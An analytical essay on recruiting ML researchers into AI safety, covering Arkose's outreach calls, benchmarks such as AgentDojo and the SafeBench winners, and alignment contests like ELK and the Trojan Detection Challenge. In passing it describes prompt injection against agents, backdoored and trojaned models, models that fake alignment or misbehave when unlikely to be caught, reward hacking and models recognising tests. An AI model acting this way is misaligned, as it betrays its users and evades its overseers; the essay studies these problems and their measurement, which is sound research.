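Most calls began with an email to someone who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The caller described possible catastrophic risks from AI, explained how safety research connected to the person's speciality, and went through suitable jobs, grants or courses. Afterwards, Arkose could introduce them to one of 41 advisers who worked on AI safety. It also offered to check people's progress on goals they set, and 114 agreed. When speaking to academics, Arkose often stressed that safety research could get funding and appear at top conferences, and it told professors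 about open grants.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke with 311 people for an average of 37 minutes, 96% of them only once. Arkose had a more ambitious aim than Gates but spent less time with each person than Gates spent on each interview.

Whether these people would have entered the field anyway depends partly on how they reached Arkose. Arkose found 179 of them (58%) by emailing conference authors. Slightly earlier, it had judged that 46% of the people it reached this way had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. If those shares hold for the 179, about 127 of them were new or nearly new to the subject. The other 42% applied directly or came through referrals from places such as MATS and 80,000 Hours. They generally knew more about AI safety already, so more of them would probably have entered the field without the call.

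The calls do not seem to have depended on their founder. In 2024, Gates handed the organisation to Victoria Brook, whose background was in medicine and neuroscience. Arkose reports that 76% of the people who gave feedback after speaking with Brook said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, compared with 79% for Gates. Brook's figure comes from only 38 people, but it suggests that a caller without a research career in ML can have a useful conversation with ML researchers, at least with those willing to talk.

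### How many of them did anything new?

Arkose reported in its closing statement that 78% of professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. According to a footnote, that percentage covers only the 52% who gave feedback, so it represents about 126 people, or 41% of all 311 professionals. If everyone else had also benefited, the share would be 89%. The true share is probably nearer 41%, since people who found a call useful have more reason to give feedback.

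People also received the feedback form immediately after the call, before they could have changed their work. Arkose said in an earlier update that the question asked how much people thought the call would change their involvement, so the 78% measures expectations.

Those expectations were modest. Of the 115 people who had given Arkose feedback, 42 said the call had brought their involvement forward by one to three months, which was the most common answer. Three reported a significant change of trajectory. Arkose considered it a great outcome to speed up a professor by one to three months, which may be right if the professor then works on alignment for years. But speeding up someone who would have joined the field anyway by two months adds only two months of work, whereas recruiting someone who would not otherwise have joined could add a career's worth.

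Arkose's only written description of its six-month survey results covers 12 respondents, from a time when it had held 223 calls. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Those three are the best evidence that a call can change what someone works on. They are a quarter of the respondents, but people with news to report were probably more likely to reply. Measured against all 223 calls, the share is just over 1%, which is too low because some calls were probably too recent for a six-month survey. The real share could be anywhere between those figures. When a reader later asked about career changes and publications, Arkose cited data privacy and shared a graph of survey answers instead of individual cases.

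Introductions to advisers had better results, though the group was again small. Of 14 people who gave Arkose feedback on an introduction, nine had spoken with the adviser within six weeks, and all nine found the connection valuable or extremely valuable.

### What the calls cost

Arkose estimated its cost at about $1,000 per call, based on a budget of $300,000 and at least 300 calls in a year. It actually held about 200 a year, which would cost $1,500 per call at the same monthly spending. If it had spent all of the $683,000 and a later $10,000 grant by the time it closed, the cost would be about $2,200 per call, or $5,500 for each of the 126 people who said their involvement had accelerated. This includes the cost of starting the organisation and maintaining its public lists of papers, jobs and grants.

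Whether $5,500 is a good price depends on how much time these people then spent on safety research, which Arkose did not report. If the call brought forward two months of full-time work by an associate professor, it was a bargain, since her salary for that time is about $33,000. If she spent one day a week on the subject over those two months, the work was worth about $6,600, and the funder roughly broke even. If she only read a few papers sooner, the money was mostly wasted.

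Arkose emailed invitations to 200 to 500 people a week and had a response rate of 2.3%. At that volume, it would have sent 16,000 to 40,000 emails over about 80 weeks, or between 90 and 220 for each of the 179 calls that came from them. Those emails would have produced roughly 370 to 920 responses, two to five times the number of calls. The difference could be because many people responded without booking a call, or because Arkose stopped emailing for long periods.

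The response rate also fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Brook took over. Arkose gave two likely reasons. It had contacted the most promising researchers first, and Brook worked in Britain, so Americans could only take calls in their mornings. The first would limit any larger version of the programme, because each further round of emails would go to people less likely to be interested. Arkose said the project could fail for lack of suitable researchers. It also conceded that changing research direction in mid-career might be too much to ask of people who knew little about the subject and usually had a single call.

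### Can mass outreach harm the field?

Arkose asked for $200,000 to run for another year and said several funders had told it that it was close to meeting their bar, but it did not get the money. When asked why, Arkose said funders had given very little feedback and often none. It suggested they might have worried that poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety, but called this just a guess. Funders could equally have thought there was too little evidence that Arkose changed what researchers worked on.

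The risk had come up before, in response to a much larger plan from a behavioural-science researcher at Harvard. He proposed recruiting all AI capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, into safety research until somebody solves alignment. He wanted to expand one-to-one conversations and have newcomers mentor the next recruits.

A critic replied that this could easily backfire by making unconvinced researchers more dismissive. They might also find an organised campaign to persuade them individually strange or even unethical. Telling so many people how powerful AI could become might prompt reckless ones to race to build it. He also thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, because more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019 and several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without accepting them. Safety research could not have absorbed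 that many newcomers anyway.

His other objection was mathematical. If progress in a field grows with the logarithm of effort, each doubling of effort brings the same gain. With 100,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, moving 1,000 people from capabilities to safety would double the effort on safety but cut the effort on capabilities by only 1%. Nearly all of the benefit would come from the extra safety research rather than from slowing capabilities. Recruiters should therefore look for whoever would add the most good safety research, wherever they work now. That could be an experienced ML researcher or a student.

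The plan's author thanked the critic, agreed with many of his points and promised a fuller answer. A supporter of the project made a stronger reply, estimating that fewer than 1,000 people at a few companies and universities were responsible for 80% of progress in capabilities. Recruiters therefore needed to convince only those people or whoever directed their research, and could practise on less influential people first. The critic accepted that this was more feasible but remained pessimistic. He thought the setting and the messenger's identity mattered as well as the arguments, so anyone trying it should work closely with people experienced in talking to AI researchers.

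Arkose's approach was somewhere between the two. It avoided rapid growth partly because it did not want AI safety to look junior or inexpert to experienced professionals, and it believed that actively unhelpful calls were rare. It took less care with its invitations, which it varied only coarsely, for example by whether the recipient worked at a university or in industry. The reassuring evidence, including the 82 replies to Gates, comes from people who had agreed to talk. Nearly 98% of Arkose's emails got no response, and there seems to be no survey of how recipients felt about AI safety afterwards.

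## Can a benchmark turn alignment into a problem that ML researchers take up?

A benchmark can attract researchers who would never have answered Arkose's email, because they can work on it without discussing the future of AI with anyone. Some of the researchers who told Gates they might be interested in alignment wanted a more specific question first, which a benchmark provides. ML researchers clearly build and use safety benchmarks, but it is much less clear that benchmarks bring them to alignment in particular, or that prizes for benchmarks lead to much work that would not have happened anyway.

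### From a worry to a score

AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, is a good example. It addresses the worry that an AI agent reading someone's email might obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Language models are vulnerable to it because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text.

The designers first have to turn the worry into a fixed problem. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each attacker's goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases. After every run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti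 and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores:

- Benign utility: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack: the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate: the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

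An outsider can now start without accepting anyone's worldview or having an opinion on superintelligence. Someone who has spent ten years attacking image classifiers can write a new attack for AgentDojo as a short piece of code. The result is also publishable, because a reviewer who knows nothing about alignment can recognise an improvement. For example, adding a detector cut the success rate of attacks against the best agents from just under 25% to 8%.

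Finally, anyone can compete, because the code is public and a leaderboard compares results. Some contests, such as the Trojan Detection Challenge, add a deadline and prize money. A public score may also reduce the need for supervision, which the MATS interviewees said was scarce. A newcomer can see from the score that an idea has failed without asking a mentor, though she can't learn from it whether the problem was worth choosing.

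### Two lists of problems

Researchers had tried to make safety concrete long before AgentDojo. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They deliberately set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which they thought could lead to speculative and imprecise discussion. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

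- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess.
- Scalable oversight: it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- Safe exploration: it tries out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean offices and now works on a factory floor.

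For each problem, Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments. To prevent side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current and initial states. But the robot would then try to stop people from changing the room. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, although "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. An expert in reinforcement learning could start on this immediately, but there was still no shared test for comparing her penalty with someone else's.

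*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided tests for several of these problems in small simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed where that reward did not match what the designer wanted. This was expected, since neither had any mechanism for handling the mismatch. Such failures give researchers who are looking for a paper to write a problem to work on.

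The second, broader list, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), divided the field into robustness (coping with attackers and unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse or hidden faults), alignment (building models that safely pursue hard-to-specify human values) and systemic safety (using ML against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes this list as wider in scope than the 2016 one.

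Hendrycks and colleagues kept the motivation for each problem separate from the suggested research, so a reader could take up the research without being convinced by the motivation. They also tied the problems to areas that ML researchers already studied. For instance, three established lines of research dealt with detecting inputs unlike the training data. These ties made it easier to enter the field and to relabel old work, because an expert in any of the three could now say that she worked on ML safety.

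Following the list properly would still have changed some people's research. Much work on robustness studied changes to an image that were too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for work on attacks that people can see and attacks that the defender has not anticipated, which require different experiments. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers changed their experiments because of either list.

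### What did SafeBench pay for?

The Center for AI Safety then offered money for the benchmarks themselves. In its first attempt, it called for benchmark ideas and promised prizes of $50,000 to $100,000, up to $500,000 in total. Entrants only had to send a brief write-up. The money came through the Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the contest was cancelled. Someone not involved in the decision thought its funding had been cut.

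SafeBench replaced it in March 2024, with $250,000 from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The rules in the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* kept the four areas of the 2021 list but renamed systemic safety "safety applications". Entrants had until 25 February 2025 to submit a paper or a detailed write-up with code. The four judges were Hendrycks, the ML professors Zico Kolter and Bo Li, and Mark Greaves of the funding programme AI2050.

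The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the measurements were to evaluate. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, a public list of contests, also mentions fine-grained scores, suitable difficulty and working code. Nearly 100 entries arrived. The eight winners appeared in the Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of its newsletter from April 2025. The first three won $50,000 each and the other five $20,000 each:

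- *Cybench* (2024) has 40 professional hacking challenges. Its authors come from computer science and law at Stanford.
- AgentDojo tests prompt injection. Its authors work on ML security at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, a company that builds security tools for AI agents.
- *BackdoorLLM* (2024) tests hidden triggers that make a language model misbehave. Yige Li and four colleagues wrote it, and it belongs to ML security.
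- CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications. Yuxuan Zhu, Daniel Kang and 14 others wrote it, and its subject is computer security.
- *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether tricks that make text models answer harmful requests also work on models that read images. Its authors work on ML robustness at Ohio State, Peking and Wisconsin–Madison.
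- *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) tests methods for catching models that only pretend to be aligned. Its authors were at Columbia, at Northeastern and independent.
- The Situational Awareness Dataset asks models more than 13,000 questions about themselves and their circumstances. Its nine authors include established alignment researchers such as Owain Evans.
- BioLP-bench, by Igor Ivanov, tests whether models can find mistakes in biology laboratory protocols.

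Five of the eight concern security or attacks on models, and robustness attracted the most entries. Only two of the eight, *Poser* and the Situational Awareness Dataset, are close to alignment, and the Center for AI Safety singled out these two as "outside-the-box". The Situational Awareness Dataset, at least, came from people already in the field. Its authors included Marius Hobbhahn, who had recorded his conversations with academics.

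The law school's involvement in Cybench is the best sign that the prize rewarded outsiders. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* reports that Andy Zhang, who was studying for degrees in law and computer science, designed Cybench and built the first version. He worked with computer science students, two computer science professors and a law professor. However, their win does not show that the prize attracted them.

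SafeBench seems to have caused less of this work than the list of winners implies. Any benchmark released after the launch on 25 March 2024 was eligible, even if work on it had started long before. JailBreakV appeared in April, at most 36 days after the launch. By then, Luo and colleagues had generated 89,940 attack prompts, selected 5,000 of them, combined them with images and tested ten models. They had almost certainly begun before they could have heard of the prize.

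*Poser* followed in May, AgentDojo in June, and Cybench and BackdoorLLM in August. All were public about six months or more before the deadline. A team could have seen the announcement in March and finished a benchmark by August, so these later dates do not rule out that the competition influenced the work. However, there were other good reasons to build AgentDojo. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) says it had already been presented at NeurIPS 2024 and attracted a lot of interest. The company also needed ways to test the security of agents for its own business.

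SafeBench was nominally an inducement prize, since the Center for AI Safety announced the money in advance, but for JailBreakV, and probably for AgentDojo, it worked as a recognition prize. The money was also a weak reason to start a new benchmark. With about 100 entries, the average entrant could expect around $2,500, which would not pay a doctoral student for long. The prize could more easily have persuaded a team to finish or document a benchmark it was already building, or to release the data, which the rules normally required.

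The benchmarks that won SafeBench were useful, but researchers might have built them without the competition. When the Center for AI Safety announced the winners, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to test models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) later described BackdoorLLM as one of the first benchmarks for backdoor attacks on language models.

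The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building* page includes SafeBench among its projects. To judge whether the contest helped build the field, the Center could ask all the entrants when they started and what they would have worked on otherwise. The answers from the roughly 90 losing teams would matter most, because those teams may include researchers who built their first safety benchmark for the contest. If those researchers then continued in safety, SafeBench may have done more for the field than one can tell from its winners.

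### When a safety score measures general ability

A benchmark can also attract researchers to the wrong work. In July 2024, while SafeBench was still open, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues) tested whether safety scores simply rise as models become more capable. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety. The title means presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety.

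They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This captured about 71% of the variation, and they called each model's position on it its capabilities score. They then compared the ranking of the models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

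ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and no models are tied. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, or 100%. If two lists rank four models in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, the correlation is 80%.

TruthfulQA asks 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and researchers often use it to study truthfulness and deception. Models' scores on it had a correlation of 81.2% with general ability and 83.1% with the computing power used in training. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore expect to improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any research on honesty.

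| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used to study scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

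Ren and colleagues set every score so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation with general ability therefore means that more capable models behaved worse. About half of the benchmarks they tested correlated strongly with general ability. They warned that companies have a public-relations reason to exploit such scores, and that researchers may relabel ordinary work as safety research to win grants.

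They wanted designers of new safety benchmarks to report this correlation and look for measures that do not rise with general ability. They also wanted developers not to claim progress on safety unless safety had improved by more than general ability would explain. Sometimes a different formula is enough. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, has two parts:

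Brier score = (calibration error)² + refinement

Suppose one model is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both have zero calibration error because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score's refinement term, accuracy multiplied by one minus accuracy, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better only because it is more accurate. On the same test questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

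A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with models' general ability. If a researcher tests the same model before and after applying a new training method, the model's size stays constant, so any gain comes from the method. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers abandon the habit too easily, since later work on image robustness dropped a measure that had controlled for ability. Funders therefore have a reason to ask for the before-and-after comparison.

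Their verdict on alignment is also harsher than their evidence supports. The two benchmarks they classify as alignment, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly measure which answers people prefer. They classify sycophancy as machine ethics, although it is a standard example of poor alignment. If we count it as alignment, one of the study's clearest results is an alignment problem that got worse as models improved, and a recruiter could reasonably offer that problem to an ML researcher.

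AgentDojo adds another complication because a model can improve on one of its scores while getting worse on another. Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models and found that attacks tended to succeed more often against the more capable ones, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. Yet the more capable models also had higher utility under attack. A company could report that higher utility as progress on safety even though attacks were succeeding more often.

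Critics have since raised problems that a correlation would not reveal. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks score safety only as pass or fail, ignoring how severe a failure is. It also criticises treating a convenient measure as the harm itself, since halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the damage it does. AgentDojo's attack success rate also ignores severity, giving the same weight to an attacker who makes the agent send a harmless email and one who obtains a security code.

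SafeBench's rules already required entrants to separate safety from general capabilities, but half of its winners measure what models can do. A model with a higher score on Cybench, CVE-Bench or BioLP-bench has more skills that someone could misuse, and one that scores well on the Situational Awareness Dataset may be better at recognising when it is being tested. Developers and governments can use these benchmarks to detect danger. The benchmarks also draw people into building and running tests, but nobody concerned about safety should want ML researchers to compete to raise the scores.

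### A career without politics

In *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, Holtman (2021) gives a different reason why benchmarks appeal to ML researchers. Software projects often have one team that decides what a system should do and another that makes it work. The team that decides has to deal with people who want incompatible things. ML researchers usually belong to the team that makes the system work, because they take the goal as given and look for better ways to reach it. Objective benchmarks then measure their progress, which Holtman describes as the promise of a "politics-free career path".

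His example is a company whose AI system learns that regulators fine the company for treating customers badly. The system finds out which customers are likely to complain and gives expensive services only to them. An ML researcher could measure how often this happens. But some people would consider the practice always wrong and others would tolerate it within normal business practice, so a benchmark designer who chooses a passing score takes a side in that disagreement.

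In Holtman's experience, most technical experts ignored or deflected gentle attempts to involve them in such decisions. He expected the same resistance to any programme that tried to interest ML researchers in every part of alignment. He thought pushing harder would be unkind and unlikely to work, so he proposed treating much of alignment as a problem of politics and systems engineering, and leaving ML researchers the parts that suit them. This is one person's experience from 2021, and he did not count how many experts responded this way.

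Holtman also noted that ML researchers were considerably enthusiastic about many of the problems on lists like the one from 2016. That fits SafeBench, where the most popular area was robustness, which has long used objective scores. If he is right, benchmarks attract ML researchers partly because somebody else has already settled the awkward questions. Building a new benchmark is less comfortable because the researchers must decide what counts as safe behaviour. Paying for benchmarks instead of high scores therefore gets ML researchers to do a little of the work that he says they avoid, although they can still decide this without consulting anyone affected.

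### Easy to score, or important for alignment?

Outside groups were still using AgentDojo in 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers, all reached through a commercial service, so the work did not require a job at an AI company. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, and credits the benchmark's fixed checks with avoiding the unreliability of a language-model judge. As the theory of benchmarks as recruitment predicts, researchers with no part in the original project took up a clear problem and published on it.

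But AgentDojo covers only a small part of alignment. It tests whether a stranger can turn an agent against its user. An agent that resisted every injection would get an excellent security score, even if it misled its user for reasons of its own. This failure is closer to what many alignment researchers worry about, and it is much harder to score because nobody can look up a model's real aims.

Clymer and colleagues tried to get round this by training 324 pairs of models so that they knew which model in each pair would misbehave. The models chose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaved well, while the other misbehaved when it was unlikely to be caught. A detection method had to pick out the second model using only situations in which both behaved identically. One of the five methods they tested identified 98% of the misbehaving models.

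This gives an ML researcher a clear score on a question central to alignment. However, Clymer and colleagues could calculate the 98% only because they had trained the fakers themselves. A model that learned to deceive its developers during ordinary training might do so differently, and the same method might miss it. A researcher could therefore reach 100% on this benchmark without knowing whether her method would work on the models that matter most.

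## What happened when alignment contests were run?

Alignment contests have drawn hundreds of entries, some from people new to the subject. It is harder to tell whether the contests brought in established ML researchers, because organisers have published lists of winners but little about what entrants did before or afterwards. Some contests asked for essays or written proposals, which alignment researchers judged. Others asked for a dataset or program that a computer could score, as is usual in ML research.

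### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano opened a contest, funded by Christiano, for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment. Entrants had to post their work publicly, and blog posts counted as well as papers. The first round drew over 40 entries. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018), they called this "much more than we dared to hope for", and they raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000.

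| Round | Entries | Awards | Money paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

These awards add up to $60,000. NunoSempere (2022), in *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, lists the same amounts for the four rounds but gives a total of $50,000, probably because of an addition error.

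Entries fell by about three quarters, while the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold. Entrants could not know how few rivals they would have, but they could see that the prize money was not shrinking. Part of the fall may come from a change in counting. People could submit several pieces of work to the earlier rounds, but Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round and limited each person to one entry in the fourth.

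The 17 awards went to 14 people. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each won in three rounds, and both were already at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. The clearest example of an established researcher among the winners is Marcus Hutter, a professor at the Australian National University. He and Tom Everitt, who was at the same university and DeepMind, won the $5,000 first prize in the second round for a paper on how reinforcement learners can become misaligned (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018).

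One reader objected that this 67-page paper was already in the works, so the prize had not caused it. A reply, apparently from Christiano, defended the award. He wanted good alignment work to receive money reliably, and thought that paying only for work the prize had caused would push every winner to claim that theirs qualified. This is a reasonable way to fund a field, but we can't tell from a list of winners whom the prize recruited. Everitt wrote that the recognition mattered more than the money.

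The prize prompted some writing. Garrabrant said that his winning first-round post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth finished, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. Finishing it also got him started writing in public. Kosoy thought that without the prize she would probably have written her winning third-round essay much later or not at all. Both already worked on alignment, so the prize changed what they published more than what they worked on.

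One apparent newcomer also commented that the prize had spurred some real effort on alignment. The commenter guessed that this was because the contest signalled that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs, and said the money was not the reason. As the rounds went on, another commenter stopped paying attention because the winners seemed to be people who would have done the work anyway. Another suggested that about 30 people had tried once and given up when they saw how polished the winning entries were.

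In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev named the last winners and closed the prize because participation had slowed from round to round. Slepnev said he had suggested stopping because he did not enjoy running a project that was not growing and had no good ideas for making it grow. He doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and expected a prize ten times larger to attract mostly bad entries. More prestige would have helped, but the organisers had little to offer. NunoSempere lists this lack of prestige and the time the organisers spent on the contest as its two bottlenecks.

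One commenter observed that no winner seemed to have had a full-time project outside alignment, unless somebody was funding them to concentrate on it. Alexander Turner, who won in the last two rounds, replied that he had developed his first winning idea in five to ten hours a week while researching computational molecule design and finishing coursework. The idea concerned side effects, and he said its core came to him within an hour of thinking about the 2016 list of concrete problems.

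Turner's account is good evidence that a clear list of problems can draw someone into alignment research. It is weaker evidence that a prize can, because he had developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and so was already trying to enter the field. He was also a student, with no established career to give up. Mowshowitz promised to write up what he had learned from the contest. Readers reminded him several times, and one who later looked for the post could not find it.

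### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, ran a much larger contest in January and February 2022. Entrants proposed ways to get an AI model to honestly report what it has learned about the world, a problem the center calls eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The center's example is a diamond in a guarded room. A model predicts what the security camera will show, and developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The model's internal calculations may reflect the theft, but a person who checks the reporter's answers sees only the picture. Training therefore rewards a reporter that tells people what they would believe as much as one that tells the truth, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And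 The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains.

Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the honest reporter, and the center's researchers then tried to describe a situation in which it would fail. One group of entrants imagined a thief who puts up the screen faster on each attempt. On the tenth, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so viewers can't see it happen. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, whereas one that predicts human beliefs switches from "stolen" to "safe". The group therefore proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers.

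The center objected that the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so a tiny change inside the predictor could also make an honest reporter's answers change suddenly. A proposal could win by surviving all the known objections, even if the center then found a new one.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced awards of $5,000 to $50,000. The top amount was for a promising idea the center had not considered, or one that took a new idea to refute. A major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The organisers therefore answered basic questions, commented on rough outlines and did not limit awards to ideas that were new to them.

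The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, and several contained tricks or objections that were new to them, but most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered.

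This was a poor return if the money was meant to buy new ideas, but it may have been useful as training, since someone who independently reaches an expert's ideas within weeks has probably understood the problem. The center did not report how many entrants kept working on it. One award recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, commented on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award "makes me want to try harder at ELK". The problem remained unsolved, and after the contest Mark Xu of the center put the chance of a full solution at perhaps one in three.

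It is also unclear how many entrants were established ML researchers. An early batch of 30 proposals came from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center paid $70,000 for the best of them. It would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy and already familiar with AI risk, but he was ineligible because he sat on the center's board.

AI Alignment Awards ran two further contests in 2022 and 2023 to raise awareness of alignment research and generate new ideas. For raising awareness, the people who read the question but did not win matter as much as the winners.

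### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In June 2022, the organisers of another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, asked for work much closer to ordinary ML research. Language models usually get better at a task as they grow, but the organisers offered a pool of $250,000 for important tasks on which larger models do worse. They wanted such tasks because they might reveal cases where training encourages behaviour that people do not want.

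Each entry was a dataset of questions with correct answers. A question in one entry redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but larger models were more likely to choose 3. The organisers tested the entries on several series of models, including some that entrants could not access, so entrants did not need a large computing budget.

The first round attracted 43 submissions, four of which won Third Prizes, the lowest tier, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*. After the second round, *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* reports a total of over 80 unique submissions and 11 Third Prizes, one more prize than the organisers had planned. The later paper *Inverse Scaling* (2023) counts 99 submissions, probably including revised versions, since entrants could improve their datasets between rounds.

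Nobody won a Second Prize or the grand prize, so most of the pool presumably went unspent. The organisers had found no robust problem of major long-term importance. A critic of the first round argued that all four winning tasks showed a lack of ability rather than a lack of alignment, and that the trends would probably not continue forever. The organisers had turned a concern about alignment into a question that ML researchers could answer with a dataset, but the answers mostly concerned narrow mistakes.

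Readers also found weaknesses in two winners from the second round. In a test of logical reasoning, the correct answer seemed always to be "yes", so a model could score full marks by always answering "yes". In the other, one of OpenAI's models stopped making the mistake when a reader changed a single capital letter to lower case. These weaknesses don't refute the general finding, but they show how much a result can depend on how a dataset's questions are written.

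The contest still produced a conventional scientific result. Its organisers analysed the 11 winning datasets and examples from earlier research, and identified four causes of inverse scaling, including models' tendency to repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt. Crowdworkers confirmed that people find many of the tasks easy. The ICLR conference lists *Inverse Scaling* among its papers, so the work reached an audience unlikely to have read the entries to the AI Alignment Prize.

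### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The contest closest to standard ML practice, held as part of NeurIPS 2022, was about trojans. These are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a neural network, and they appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the network's owner may not notice them before they cause harm. Teams received thousands of small image-recognition networks and had to work out which contained trojans and what the trojans did. In a separate track, they had to build trojans that were hard to find.

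The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) offered $50,000 from Open Philanthropy. First-place teams could also co-author a paper about the results and give a talk at NeurIPS. Students who could not otherwise take part could apply for $100 in computing credits. The rules barred teams from training extra networks, because that would have favoured those with more computing power. The organisers thus removed or reduced several barriers that keep ML researchers out of alignment.

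On the website, the organisers said trojans mattered beyond security because they were the closest modern analogue to a future AI system that might behave well until it had enough power to escape human control. But a team could ignore this and work only on improving its score.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report that 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. Those 70 sent in 1,210, or about 17 each, which suggests that many kept improving their methods after seeing a score. The winners beat the existing methods by a wide margin:

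| Task | Best existing method tested | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| Tell networks with trojans from clean ones | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Identify the output that a trojan produces | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger within an image | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect trojans made with a competing team's method | 60.3% | 100% |

The two detection scores give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen network with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The score for locating triggers measures how well the predicted area overlaps the true one.

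Mazeika and colleagues had designed these trojans to be hard to detect, and were surprised by how well the teams did. However, most winning teams used different approaches for different kinds of network, so their success may not carry over to a new kind. The scoring in the track for building trojans was also flawed. Teams could gain by pushing two of the detectors below 50%, even though a defender could then do better than chance by reversing the detectors' answers.

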